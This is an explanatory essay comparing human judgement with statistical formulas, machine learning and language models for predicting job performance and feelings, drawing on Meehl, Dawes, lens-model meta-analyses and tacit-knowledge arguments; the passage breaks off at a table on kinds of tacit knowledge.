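# Can algorithms match human judgement about feelings and job performance?

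## The argument for human judgement and how to test it

Managers, doctors, teachers and therapists spend much of their working day judging how people feel and predicting how well they will do. Researchers have compared human judges with simple formulas since at least 1928, when a sociologist did so for prisoners on parole. They now run similar comparisons with machine learning and with language models, the programs behind chatbots. A common view is that no program can judge people as well as an experienced person can. That view combines several claims about people, evidence and the future, and each needs its own test.

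*A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical manager choosing among five candidates for a middle-management post. Each candidate has a score out of 5 on an ability test, a conscientiousness questionnaire, a "biodata" scale (scored facts about the person's past) and a structured interview. Candidate 5 has the best scores overall, but the manager's general impression of her is only 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for candidates 2 and 3. If we add to the example that she seemed flat in the interview and the manager suspects she doesn't really want the job, the manager has to judge both how she feels about the job today and how well she would do it over the next few years.

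### The argument in premises

The case for trusting the manager here, and for keeping algorithms in their place, goes roughly like this:

1. Human judgement uses experience and unconscious leanings that nobody can write down as rules.
2. It combines evidence non-linearly. A weak interview might be a warning in a candidate with poor test scores and mere nerves in a candidate with excellent ones.
3. Outcomes depend on extrinsic factors, meaning circumstances outside the person: a new boss, an illness in the family, a recession.
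4. So algorithms cannot match human judgement.
5. So humans should stay in the decision.

When Pew Research Center (2017) asked people why they would not apply for a job where a computer algorithm evaluated candidates, 41% answered that technology cannot capture an applicant's true nature. "Not every quality can be quantitatively measured by a computer," one 22-year-old woman wrote. Professionals hold similar views, even when they know the research. *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection* (Highhouse, 2008) reports a survey in which 206 human resources staff agreed, by more than three to one, that tests are an effective way to evaluate candidates. By the same margin, they agreed that an informal chat tells you more, and that you can "read between the lines" to see who is suitable. Highhouse thinks they are wrong about the chat, but he presents their side fairly,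 including the claim by some executive assessors that each fact about a candidate only makes sense in light of all the others.

Step 4 doesn't follow from the claims about unwritable experience and non-linear reasoning, because those claims describe how people judge, not how accurately. A formula doesn't have to reproduce a manager's thinking to rank five candidates as well as the manager does. Step 4 also requires that the unwritable or non-linear part of the thinking makes the judgement more accurate, which could easily be false. A manager's unconscious leaning might come from hard-won skill or from a dislike of quiet people.

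Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book started the modern debate, accepted much of the first premise but rejected the conclusion. In *Wanted – A Good Cookbook* (1956), he wrote that a therapist has certain powers that are practically impossible to duplicate, because the therapist is an organism like the client, but he didn't expect those powers to improve straight prediction. If he was right, the manager might be better than an algorithm at sensing that candidate 5 is unhappy but no better at forecasting her performance, which is a reason to test the two judgements separately.

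The premise about outside circumstances has a different problem, because those circumstances limit the manager as well as the formula. Nobody at the hiring interview knows that candidate 5's future boss will resign in March. Highhouse makes this point against the search for a perfect assessment, since many of the things that determine performance can't be known at the time of hire. Outside circumstances favour the manager only when the manager knows something about them that the formula doesn't include, such as that the company is about to close the department. Giving the formula the same fact can sometimes remove that advantage.

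Getting from step 4 to step 5 requires the assumption that whoever is more accurate should decide. Someone can reject that assumption and still want a human in the decision, perhaps because a rejected applicant is owed a person who will hear an objection and answer for the outcome. So step 5 can be true even if step 4 is false, and evidence that formulas predict well does not by itself refute step 5. But anyone who defends step 5 on grounds of accuracy is also claiming that a person who reviews the formula's output improves it.

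### Cues, criteria and two ways of combining evidence

A *cue* is a piece of evidence that goes into a judgement, such as a test score, an interview answer or a flat tone of voice. The *criterion* is the measured outcome against which researchers score the judgement. Meijer and colleagues make choosing the criterion the first step in their procedure and remark that people often skip it. An employer who only wants someone who performs the tasks well may need different cues from one who also wants a friendly colleague.

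Our manager needs a criterion for job performance, usually a supervisor's rating, and one for the feeling, usually the candidate's own report. Both are flawed human reports, so even a program that predicted them perfectly would be predicting what people say about performance and feelings.

*Validity* is the correlation between a prediction and its criterion. It is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when the prediction is perfect.

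*Holistic judgement*, which older writers call clinical, means combining cues in one's head without a fixed rule. *Mechanical prediction*, also called statistical or actuarial, uses a fixed rule to combine them. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) count any procedure, from a regression formula to a plain sum or lookup table, as mechanical if it yields precisely reproducible predictions.

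The table illustrates this with the five candidates. It gives their four scores, the manager's impression of each, and their totals under two rules. One rule adds up the scores. The other counts the ability test and the interview twice.

| Candidate | Ability test | Conscientiousness | Biodata | Interview | Simple sum | Test and interview doubled | Manager's impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
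| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 22 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 13 | 20.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 11 | 16 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 17 | 25 | 2.5 |

Candidate 5 ranks first under both rules, though candidates 2 and 4 swap places. The manager, going by impression, would pick candidate 2 or 3, and candidate 3 ranks last under both rules.

As Meijer and colleagues stress, the distinction concerns only how the judge combines the information, not whether that information is hard data or soft impressions. The interview score in the table is partly subjective but still goes into the sum. One can even add the manager's overall impression as a fifth cue, and candidate 5 still wins, with 19.5 against 18 for candidate 1. A holistic judgement can also be well reasoned, as when a manager writes a full page of good reasons for preferring candidate 2.

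Practitioners often confuse holistic and mechanical methods. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment*, surveyed two groups of people who make hiring decisions, one of 93, mostly German, and one of 230, mostly American. In both groups, more than 80% said they most often used a holistic method. After reading an explanation of the two methods, participants classified three short hiring stories. Only 43% of the first group and 7% of the second got all three right. Some of the resistance to formulas may therefore come from a mistaken belief about what they require, such as throwing away the interview.

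### Three kinds of algorithm

"Code cannot capture it" is a different objection depending on the code.

This argument is a serious objection to hand-written rules, because somebody has to choose the cues and set the weights. That was done for the rule in the table and for the Apgar score, in which medical staff give a newborn 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone. A manager who can't say what seemed off about candidate 5 can't write a rule for it. But the manager can still rate that impression, and a rule can use the rating.

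An employer can fit a model to outcomes without anyone having to state the rule. A regression or machine-learning method uses past hires' scores at entry and their later performance to find the weights that best link the two. The weight of one cue can depend on another, so the model can in principle capture non-linear reasoning. The employer can also fit the model to the manager's own past judgements, which captures some of what the manager does without requiring an explanation. The objection still holds if what the manager senses leaves no trace in the recorded cues, or if there are too few past cases to learn from. Many employers will never hire 200 people for the same post, and Meijer and colleagues note that with samples of about 200 or fewer, equal weights often do almost as well as fitted ones if the best weights would not differ much anyway.

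Unlike a formula, a language model trained on a huge body of text can read an interview transcript directly, without anyone first turning the answers into numbers. This is relevant to a complaint in Neumann and colleagues' surveys, where 35% of the mostly German respondents who did not always use a formula said they could not or did not want to quantify all their information (18% in the mostly American group). Nobody can reduce a language model's way of weighing an answer to a short list of rules either, so this no longer distinguishes human judgement. The objection therefore has to narrow to the claim that the transcript leaves out what matters, such as a flat tone of voice, or that the model's scores are unrelated to performance.

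That last point can be tested with ordinary methods. *Exploring a New Competency Modeling Process with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes setting aside some interviews, having the model score them on the competencies that should separate high performers from low ones, and comparing the scores with how the interviewees performed. But a language model's output is often somewhat random, so the same transcript can get two different scores. A model run that way isn't quite mechanical by Grove and Meehl's standard, which requires exact reproducibility.

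### What a given validity is worth

Correlations are hard to picture. A validity of .4 means that the prediction accounts for 16% (.4 squared) of the variance in the criterion. That sounds like very little, and most people have no intuitive sense of variance.

Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, offers something easier to hold on to. Pick two people at random. What is the chance that the one with the higher score also does better? For a validity of r it is

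1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The reasoning is short. Take the difference between the two people's scores and the difference between their later performances. The score has ordered the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign. If scores and performance are jointly normal with correlation r, then the two differences are as well, and the formula gives the probability that their signs agree.

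This probability is 50% at r = 0, about 56% at r = .2, 63% at r = .4 and 70% at r = .6. In *Analytic and Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Common-Language Effect Size Estimate*, Li and Tze (2021) repeat Dunlap's illustration, which uses the same formula for a slightly different question. If the heights of fathers and sons have a correlation of .4, a father of above-average height has a 63% chance of having a son of above-average height. They also note that the conversion assumes normality, so it is only approximate for data that are not normally distributed.

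The figure is an average over all possible pairs, and close pairs are much harder to rank correctly. Under the same assumptions, with r = .4, the score ranks two applicants correctly about 53% of the time when they are a quarter of a standard deviation apart on it, and about 73% of the time when they are two standard deviations apart.

Differences between methods also look smaller in these terms. Grove and Meehl count a validity of .57 against .50 as a win for one method, which means ranking roughly 69 pairs in a hundred correctly instead of 67. That difference hardly matters for one hire, but it might matter a good deal to an employer who makes thousands of hires.

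Some published figures look far better than these, but they may use a different criterion. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested language models on pairs of artificial résumés in which one applicant was better qualified. Most models chose the better-qualified applicant more than 95% of the time when the résumés differed clearly, but many fell below 90% when the résumés were most alike. The paper calls this share "criterion validity", but it isn't a correlation, and the criterion is qualifications on paper. A model could score 95% and still be poor at predicting who will do well in the job.

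### Three senses of "match"

"An algorithm matches a manager" can mean that it is as accurate as the manager when both use the same information, as accurate when each uses all the information they can get, or as fit to make the decision. People switch between these meanings, often within one argument.

Whether an algorithm can match a person given the same cues depends on how well each combines the evidence. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout (2005) argue that statistical rules given the same evidence as human experts predict at least as reliably, and usually more reliably. They call this the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling, and a long record of comparisons supports it. A defender of the manager can accept the rule but reply that the evidence is never the same, since the manager saw candidate 5's face during the interview and the formula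 received only a score of 3 for it.

Letting the human and the algorithm each use all the information they can get would answer that reply, and most of the older studies went some way towards doing so. In the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, the human always had at least as much information as the formula, and in most of them had more. When the human had more, a human win could come from better judgement or just from the extra information, but extra information can't explain a win or tie for the formula. Those studies didn't give the algorithm all the information it could get, which for a language model might now include the full recording of the interview.

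Whether a person or an algorithm should decide depends on more than accuracy. In the Pew survey, another 20% of the people who would avoid algorithmic hiring said that the process would be too impersonal, and more accurate predictions might not change their minds. Someone also has to define a good hire, notice when a test score has been entered for the wrong person, and explain the result to rejected applicants. These considerations don't all favour the manager. Meijer and colleagues say a major advantage of a written rule is that an employer can show exactly how it reached a decision and later check whether the rule worked. A manager who passed over candidate 5 because she seemed flat may find it hard to do either.

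## How people and formulas combine the same evidence

A manager who forgives candidate 5's middling interview because her test scores are excellent is reasoning non-linearly. A simple sum can't do this, since it gives an interview point the same value for every candidate. If such reasoning improves predictions, people should predict better than simple formulas when both use the same cues. Psychologists have looked for this result since the 1950s and have rarely found it.

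### The record since 1954

Meehl's 1954 book collected studies in which trained people and statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, and he concluded that the formulas generally did better. Dawes (1979) reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that in 1965 Meehl could point to only one study in which clinicians had done better, and that in 1968 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg argued that they hadn't really done better in that one either. Dawes also searched the literature and found no study in which clinical judgement did better than a formula when both used the same codable cues (cues that can be turned into numbers).

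*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour that compared human judges with a mechanical rule. It converted their results, including hit rates and correlations, to a common scale and averaged them. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the human judges were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, roughly half, the two methods were about equally accurate. A later meta-analysis of hiring and admissions by Kuncel and colleagues also favoured mechanical prediction.

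So a formula often makes an employer's judgements little or no more accurate, but it rarely makes them less accurate. This is evidence against the premise, because if non-linear reasoning gave people a large advantage, they should have won more than a handful of comparisons. But counting wins doesn't explain why people lose. A manager might understand how cues interact but lose the benefit by being careless with everything else. To find out whether this happens, we have to split the manager's accuracy into parts.

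### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed a way of thinking about judgement, called the lens model, that makes this possible. Suppose our manager rates 100 candidates from their four scores, and the employer hires them all and later measures their performance. A researcher can then fit two regressions. One finds the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts performance, and the other finds the weighted sum that best reproduces the manager's ratings. Each leaves something over, because neither performance nor the manager follows a sum exactly. The lens model equation links these pieces:

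r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

- r_a is the validity of the manager's ratings.
- R_e is the correlation between performance and the best weighted sum of the cues. It tells us how predictable performance is from these cues, if we only allow sums.
- R_s is the correlation between the manager's ratings and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. Researchers usually call it consistency.
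- G is the correlation between the outputs of the two sums. It is 1 if the manager weights the cues in the right proportions.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave over.

Useful non-linear reasoning would show up in C. For example, the manager might rate candidate 5 higher than those usual weights imply, because of some pattern in her scores, and she might then perform better than the best sum predicts. If this keeps happening, C is positive. C also reflects useful cues that the manager noticed and the researcher didn't list, such as a reference from a trusted colleague, so a positive C doesn't prove that the manager reasons non-linearly. C can also be zero even if the manager's reasoning is as intricate as the manager claims, because that reasoning may have nothing to do with who performs well.

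Let R_e = .7, R_s = .8, G = .9 and C = .1. The linear part of the manager's validity is .9 × .7 × .8 = .504. The remaining part is .1 × .714 × .6 = .043. The two parts add up to a validity of about .55.

We can replace the manager with the weighted sum that best reproduces the manager's ratings. This model of the judge uses the manager's weights but applies them the same way every time, so R_s becomes 1. The C part disappears because the weighted sum fully accounts for the model's ratings. The validity is then G × R_e = .63. The model ranks about 72 in 100 pairs of candidates correctly, compared with about 68 for the manager.

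In this example, the model predicted more accurately than the manager, even though it left out some useful insight the manager had. For the two to tie, C would have to be about .29, nearly three times its value here.

### Noise

The usual explanation for why a model of a manager's ratings beats the manager is noise, the unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. The manager might rate the same file 3 on Monday and 4 on Thursday, or rate a candidate lower because the previous one was superb. Fitting the model averages over these inconsistencies, and the model then gives the same file the same rating every time.

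R_s falls below 1 when the manager is erratic, but also when the manager follows a complicated rule perfectly, so it can't show on its own which is happening. To measure noise directly, researchers give people the same cases twice. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) uses figures from a review by Ashton, in which professionals' repeated judgements of the same cases had an average correlation of .78. For medical judgements it uses .73.

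If the variation is random, it multiplies validity by the square root of that repeat correlation. The square root of .78 is .88, so a judge whose validity would be .63 without noise has a validity of about .56. This drop is close to the gap in the worked example, even if the judge uses the right weights and understands the job.

Averaging ratings from several independent judges also removes some of the noise in human judgement. An employer who distrusts formulas can therefore get part of their benefit by having three managers rate each candidate separately and averaging the ratings.

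### What the lens studies measured

Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) collected lens model results from 78 papers, covering 259 task environments (each a particular judgement task under particular conditions) and almost 320,000 individual judgements. The 2008 journal version covers 249 environments, so its averages may differ a little. The average judge had a validity of .55, while models of the judges had an average validity of .64. R_e averaged .79, R_s .80, G .81 and C only .05.

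The average for C is probably too low, because Karelaia and Hogarth set C to zero for the many experiments that didn't report it. They think this is reasonable given how the experimenters generated the data, but many of the zeros are still assumptions. The subsets are more informative. C averaged .17 among experts and .03 among novices, so experts seem to use something worthwhile that a weighted sum of the listed cues misses.

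The experts' average C of .17 reflects real insight, which came fairly close to making up for their inconsistency. Their other averages were .74 for R_e, .83 for R_s and .68 for G. With these values, the equation gives a validity of about .48 for the expert and .50 for the model of the expert, and C would have to reach about .23 for a tie. This is only a rough check, since the equation holds exactly for individual judges and not for averages across studies. But it agrees with Karelaia and Hogarth's own comparison, in which models of the judges had the higher average validity in every category of task and judge.

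Some of that insight probably has little to do with combining cues. C averaged .13 when judges had to find or read the cues themselves and .03 when they received them as a list of numbers. In tasks with more than three cues, judges who had to find or read them also had much higher validity, .62 against .46. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that these judges were relying on information missing from the researchers' models. That is a good reason to let the manager conduct the interview, but it doesn't show that the manager is better than a formula at combining the interview with the test score.

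Kaufmann and colleagues analysed a smaller set of 31 studies and left out any in which judges got feedback or could learn during the task. The average validity fell to .39, close to the .44 that Karelaia and Hogarth found for tasks without learning. The table compares the judges with models of those judges, before correction for measurement error.

| Field | Judges | Models of the judges |
|---|---|---|
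| Medicine | .40 | .41 |
| Business | .50 | .47 |
| Education | .39 | .51 |
| Psychology | .22 | .26 |
| Other | .44 | .60 |
| All fields | .39 | .46 |

In business the judges were slightly more accurate than their models, and in medicine the two were nearly equal. A gap of .03 is weak evidence of a difference, because Kaufmann and colleagues estimated the models' validities by multiplying the average G by the average R_e, and because the psychology and all-fields rows include five fewer tasks for the models than for the judges. Still, the models' advantage clearly varies by field.

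Correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies raises both figures, to .45 for judges and .62 for models. Kaufmann and colleagues report an overall gain of .23 for the models, but this compares corrected models with uncorrected judges. Correcting both gives a gain of .17. For an employer making a decision now, the uncorrected gain of .07 is more relevant, because managers' judgements and performance ratings contain errors in practice.

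### Copying the judge and choosing the weights

In 1970, Goldberg tested models of judges on a hard clinical problem. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used psychiatric patients' 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, to predict whether each of 861 patients would later be diagnosed as neurotic or psychotic. Dawes reports that a linear model of each psychologist's judgements predicted the diagnoses more accurately than the psychologist did in 26 of the 29 cases. The average gain in accuracy was small, from .28 to .31.

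Dawes knew of one published exception, a 1976 study in which Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers got 74% right on average, and the models of their judgements got 72%. Goldberg noticed that several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When he rescaled them and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on, so the result depended on how the ratios were scaled. Dawes also points out that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, would have classified 80% of the firms correctly.

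Dawes tested whether a model of an expert captures the expert's wisdom by comparing the expert's weights with arbitrary ones. He distinguishes between proper linear models, whose weights are chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible, and improper ones, whose weights are set in some other way. A regression fitted to past hires' performance is proper. A model of the manager is improper because its weights come from the manager's behaviour, not from anyone's performance, and a model with equal weights is also improper.

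Dawes and Bernard Corrigan even tried random weights. They set the sign of each weight so that a better score always counted in a candidate's favour, but drew its size at random. They repeated this 10,000 times for each task. The table shows the average validities that Dawes reports. The "regression" column gives the validity of regression weights in cases the researchers hadn't used to fit them.

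| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Value of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

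Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights. The model of the judge therefore seems to beat the judge because it is consistent, and the judge's weights seem to add little beyond whether each cue counts for or against the outcome. Equal weights did better than both the judges and their models in all five tasks.

The .19 correlation in the faculty-ratings row probably understates how well the committee judged students. The researchers could compare committee ratings for only 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted. Its ratings therefore had less room to vary, which lowered their correlation with any other measure.

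Equal weights work because small changes in the weights hardly change the ranking. Suppose one employer counts the first of two cues twice, and another counts the second twice. If the cues are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the two employers' totals still have a correlation of .80. If the cues have a correlation of .5, this rises to .93. Regression weights are better in principle, but Dawes suggests that an employer may need as many as 15 or 20 past cases per cue before regression weights do better than equal weights. Equal weights did better in the grades studies, which had 90 students and 10 cues, while regression did much better in Goldberg's study, which had 861 patients and 11 cues.

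The same method works for at least one feeling that people tend to think arithmetic can't predict. A physician challenged Dawes to predict how well he and his wife got along, and Dawes proposed subtracting a couple's rate of arguments from their rate of lovemaking. In data from 42 couples, only 2 of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. In a follow-up, 27 people kept records and rated their own happiness. The difference between the two rates had a correlation of .40 with those ratings, while neither rate by itself was significantly correlated with them. The samples were small, and the formula wasn't compared with a therapist's predictions.

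Equal weights can also lower validity. Meijer and colleagues warn that this may happen when one cue is strong and the others are weak and overlap with it. Suppose an ability test has a validity of .5, an informal chat has a validity of .1, and the two have a correlation of .5. Their equally weighted sum has a validity of (.5 + .1)/√3, or about .35, so the employer would predict performance better with the test alone.

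People still have to choose the cues. Dawes argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for and at coding it, but bad at combining the information. Dawes and Corrigan's advice was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add." Dawes's best illustration is a study by Hillel Einhorn, in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. The doctors coded what they saw and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival.

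### Why a sum can imitate an interaction

The ellipse task in the table is the most direct test of the premise about non-linear reasoning. Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson gave each ellipse a value based on its size, shape and shade of grey. They multiplied these properties in pairs and added the products, so each property mattered more when the others were high. People estimated the values and learned the right answer after every trial. Their estimates reached .84, while an equally weighted sum of the three properties, which can't represent interactions, reached .97.

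A smaller example shows why. Take two independent cues, X and Y, each scored from 1 to 5 with every score equally likely, and let performance be their product. An extra point on X is now worth five times as much to a candidate who has 5 on Y as to one who has 1. Each cue has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, and the average of its square is 11. From this we get:

- the variance of X + Y is 2 + 2 = 4
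- the variance of XY is 11² − 3⁴ = 40
- the covariance of X + Y with XY is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12

The sum and the product of the two cues both rise whenever either cue rises. Their correlation is 12/√(4 × 40), or about .95, so the sum accounts for 90% of the variance in the product. They disagree mainly about candidates who score high on one cue and low on the other. A candidate with scores of 5 and 1 has the same sum as a candidate with scores of 3 and 3, but a product of 5 rather than 9.

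The manager's reasoning about nerves gives a similar result. We can model it by treating performance as the test score plus a bonus or penalty for an interview above or below average. The weight on this adjustment falls steadily from 1 for candidates with the lowest test score to 0 for those with the highest, whose bad interviews we forgive completely. If the cues have the same distribution as before, the simple sum of test and interview correlates .90 with performance, and the best weighted sum correlates .95.

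Real performance also depends on luck and things nobody measured, so suppose its correlation with the product of the two cues is only .5. A manager who understood the interaction perfectly and applied it consistently would have a validity of .5, while simply adding the cues would have a validity of about .47. The manager would rank roughly one more pair of candidates in a hundred correctly. That advantage would disappear if the manager's ratings of the same candidates on two occasions correlated at .78. A manager can therefore be right that the cues interact and still gain almost nothing from knowing it.

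### Patterns that a sum misses

In all these examples, a higher score on one cue goes with a better outcome, whatever the scores on the other cues. Dawes calls this conditional monotonicity. When it doesn't hold, a sum of the scores can completely fail to predict the outcome.

In a crossover interaction, a cue that helps some people hurts others. A person who likes detailed instructions may do well under a controlling boss and badly under a hands-off one, while an independent person does the opposite. Suppose X is the person's liking for instructions and Y is the boss's fondness for giving them, each scored from 1 to 5, and performance is (X − 3)(Y − 3), which is high when both scores are high or both are low. The correlation between the sum of X and Y and performance is exactly zero, and no other choice of weights helps. But somebody who understands the pattern can replace the two cues with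 one, how closely the person and boss match, and put that into a sum. The human contribution is then to spot the pattern and code it, which Dawes thinks people do well.

Rare combinations of scores cause a different problem. For example, an employer might hire bookkeepers on ability and honesty, each scored from 1 to 5. Suppose the sum predicts performance perfectly except for people with 5 for ability and 1 for honesty, who embezzle and so perform as badly as someone with 1 on both. If the scores are independent and equally likely, one candidate in 25 has this combination. The sum still has a correlation of .93 with performance, which would be impressive in a published study, but it gives every embezzler an average score. A manager who can see the danger has an advantage over the sum here. The employer can also write the exception into the rule ("reject anyone with 1 for honesty") and keep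 the procedure mechanical.

A flexible model may find such patterns without anybody pointing them out. A random forest, for example, averages many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree can first split cases by ability, then split only the high-ability cases by honesty. But the model may have too few examples to learn from. Among 200 past bookkeepers, we would expect about eight with the dangerous combination. Four cues scored from 1 to 5 give 625 possible combinations, so most of them must have no examples among 200 hires. A manager learning from the same 200 hires has no more examples, but can work out that able, dishonest bookkeepers are a risk without having met one.

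### A recent test on jurors

*Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues, 2026) compared flexible models with jury consultants, who advise lawyers on which potential jurors to reject. The researchers recruited 410 mock jurors online, had them fill in a questionnaire about their backgrounds and attitudes, and asked them for a verdict in a written case about wrongful dismissal. Three consultants read the completed questionnaires and the case materials, then predicted whether each juror would lean towards the employee or the employer.

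The researchers kept 137 jurors out of the training data to test the predictions. The consultants' majority vote predicted the verdict correctly for 69.3% of them, and a random forest did so for 81.8%. A nearest-neighbours model, which finds the most similar past jurors and predicts the verdict that most of them gave, reached 79.6%. The reported precision and recall imply that always guessing the more common verdict would have scored about 57%, so the consultants had some skill. The random forest was right about 21 jurors whom the consultants got wrong, and the reverse was true for only 4.

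Disagreement between consultants is unlikely to explain the result. They agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of .76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and the majority vote had already reduced the effect of some of their differences.

The models and the consultants had the same information about each juror, but the models had also learned from 273 other jurors' verdicts in the same case, and the consultants hadn't seen any. Murthy and colleagues' description of the comparison as one under "identical informational constraints" is therefore true only of the individual jurors. A lawyer preparing for a real trial wouldn't have such verdicts, and a consultant who had studied them might have closed part of the gap. The study also involves only one case and three consultants, and its main comparison leaves out a simple sum of the attitude questions.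 If that sum would also have scored 80%, the models' ability to handle interactions added nothing. So the study is decent evidence that a trained model can beat professionals at reading questionnaires, but very weak evidence about whether non-linear reasoning was the reason.

### Were the comparisons fair?

Defenders of human judgement have long complained that researchers withhold the information judges usually have, which is a reasonable complaint about many lens studies. A clinician who normally talks to patients, for example, gets only 11 numbers and does worse than a formula designed to use them. The complaint is less convincing against the wider record, since the human judges in Grove and Meehl's review had at least as much information as the formula. Grove, Zald and colleagues even found that clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview.

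One small study in Kaufmann and colleagues' collection suggests that the value of meeting someone depends on what you want to predict about them. Eight students predicted other students' scores on an attitude scale and a psychology exam, sometimes from interviews and sometimes from written profiles. Interviews raised the correlation for attitudes from .05 to .23, but made almost no difference for exam scores (.46 against .45). With only eight judges, this is weak evidence. Whether managers make good use of facts that only they know is a separate question, about overruling a formula.

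Few individual judges beat even simple formulas, which weakens another objection, that the experts weren't good enough. Dawes recalls a university vice-president who told him that his research only proved he had used poor judges. Only 5 of Goldberg's 29 psychologists beat equal weights, and none beat the regression. None of the Illinois students who predicted grades beat equal weights, and only 9 of Libby's 43 loan officers did better than the single ratio of assets to liabilities. Across Kaufmann and colleagues' studies, experts had an average validity of .37 and students .40, though the two groups mostly worked on different tasks.

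How accurately people predict seems to depend more on the task than on their job title. Four weather forecasters, two of them students, predicted the next day's temperatures with a correlation of .96, while 16 insurance managers' predictions of how well salesmen would do had a correlation of only .13 with the salesmen's success a year later. Some manager may well judge people as accurately as these forecasters judge temperatures. An employer who thinks they have such a manager can test this by writing down the manager's predictions before the outcomes are known and checking them later, as Dawes recommends to clinicians.

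The objection that researchers chose tasks to suit formulas is stronger. Of Karelaia and Hogarth's environments, 208 came from laboratories and 48 from the field, and most of the laboratory tasks used cues that were unrelated to each other, which is unusual in life. They found some evidence that models of judges outperform the judges by more in the laboratory, although the models also did better in the field. A study of this kind also needs many similar cases, numerical cues and an outcome that somebody can measure fairly soon, so it wouldn't suit a decision like choosing a co-founder.

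Dawes admits that grades and diagnoses are short-term outcomes. He replies that distant outcomes are harder for everybody to predict, and that nobody has given a reason why formulas should get worse faster than people. That seems right, but it shifts the burden of proof and doesn't supply the missing studies of distant outcomes.

Critics also told Dawes that correlations don't reflect how much worse some mistakes are than others. He answered that most selection means picking the best few from a list, and that correlations measure ranking well. His answer works for an employer choosing between five decent candidates for middle management, but less well for the bookkeepers. There, a rule with a validity of .93 gives the embezzlers an average score, and one embezzler can cost more than all the good hires bring in.

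## Tacit knowledge, experience and unconscious bias

In most of the comparisons so far, someone had first turned the evidence into numbers, and an experienced manager might object that this step left out the real skill. Years of interviewing may have taught the manager many things that never reach the scores because the manager can't put them into words. This objection defeats algorithms only if experience has given the manager knowledge, not just confidence, and programs can't acquire that knowledge.

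### Knowing more than we can tell

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that a person can use but can't fully state. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, you can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, but you can't write instructions that would let a stranger do it.

The economist David Autor used the idea of tacit knowledge to explain which jobs computers take over. A programmer has to spell out every step of a task, so a task that people can't explain, like driving through traffic, is hard to automate. In 2014 Autor named this obstacle Polanyi's paradox. It helps explain why computers took over bookkeeping long before they could hold a conversation.

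The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus went further, arguing that symbolic AI (programs that apply hand-written rules to symbols) would fail because skilled performance depends on having a body and being in a particular situation (*Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, 2026). Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described how people acquire a skill. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, while an expert sees what to do without consulting them. If that's right, a manager who tries to state the rule behind a hunch will mostly recall the rules that beginners use, and a program built from those answers will choose candidates the way a beginner would.

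That is a strong argument against writing rules down, but it leaves open whether a program could acquire the skill some other way. The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, which makes this question easier to answer. *Relational* tacit knowledge goes unstated for social reasons, such as when nobody asks, someone is keeping a secret, or an expert doesn't realise what a novice needs to hear. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in people's bodies and brains, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people keep up with it by living among its members. Cycling in city traffic takes collective knowledge because you have to know what the local drivers expect of you.

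| Kind | Example in hiring | Can someone write the rule? | Can a program learn it from examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | The manager knows that one department head drives people away, but has never said so | Yes, once somebody asks | Yes, if the staff records show it |
| Somatic | The manager hears boredom in a voice without knowing which sounds give it away | Rarely | Often, if there are enough recordings |
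| Collective | The manager knows what counts as pushy in this office this year | Partly, until the norm changes | Partly, from recent examples |

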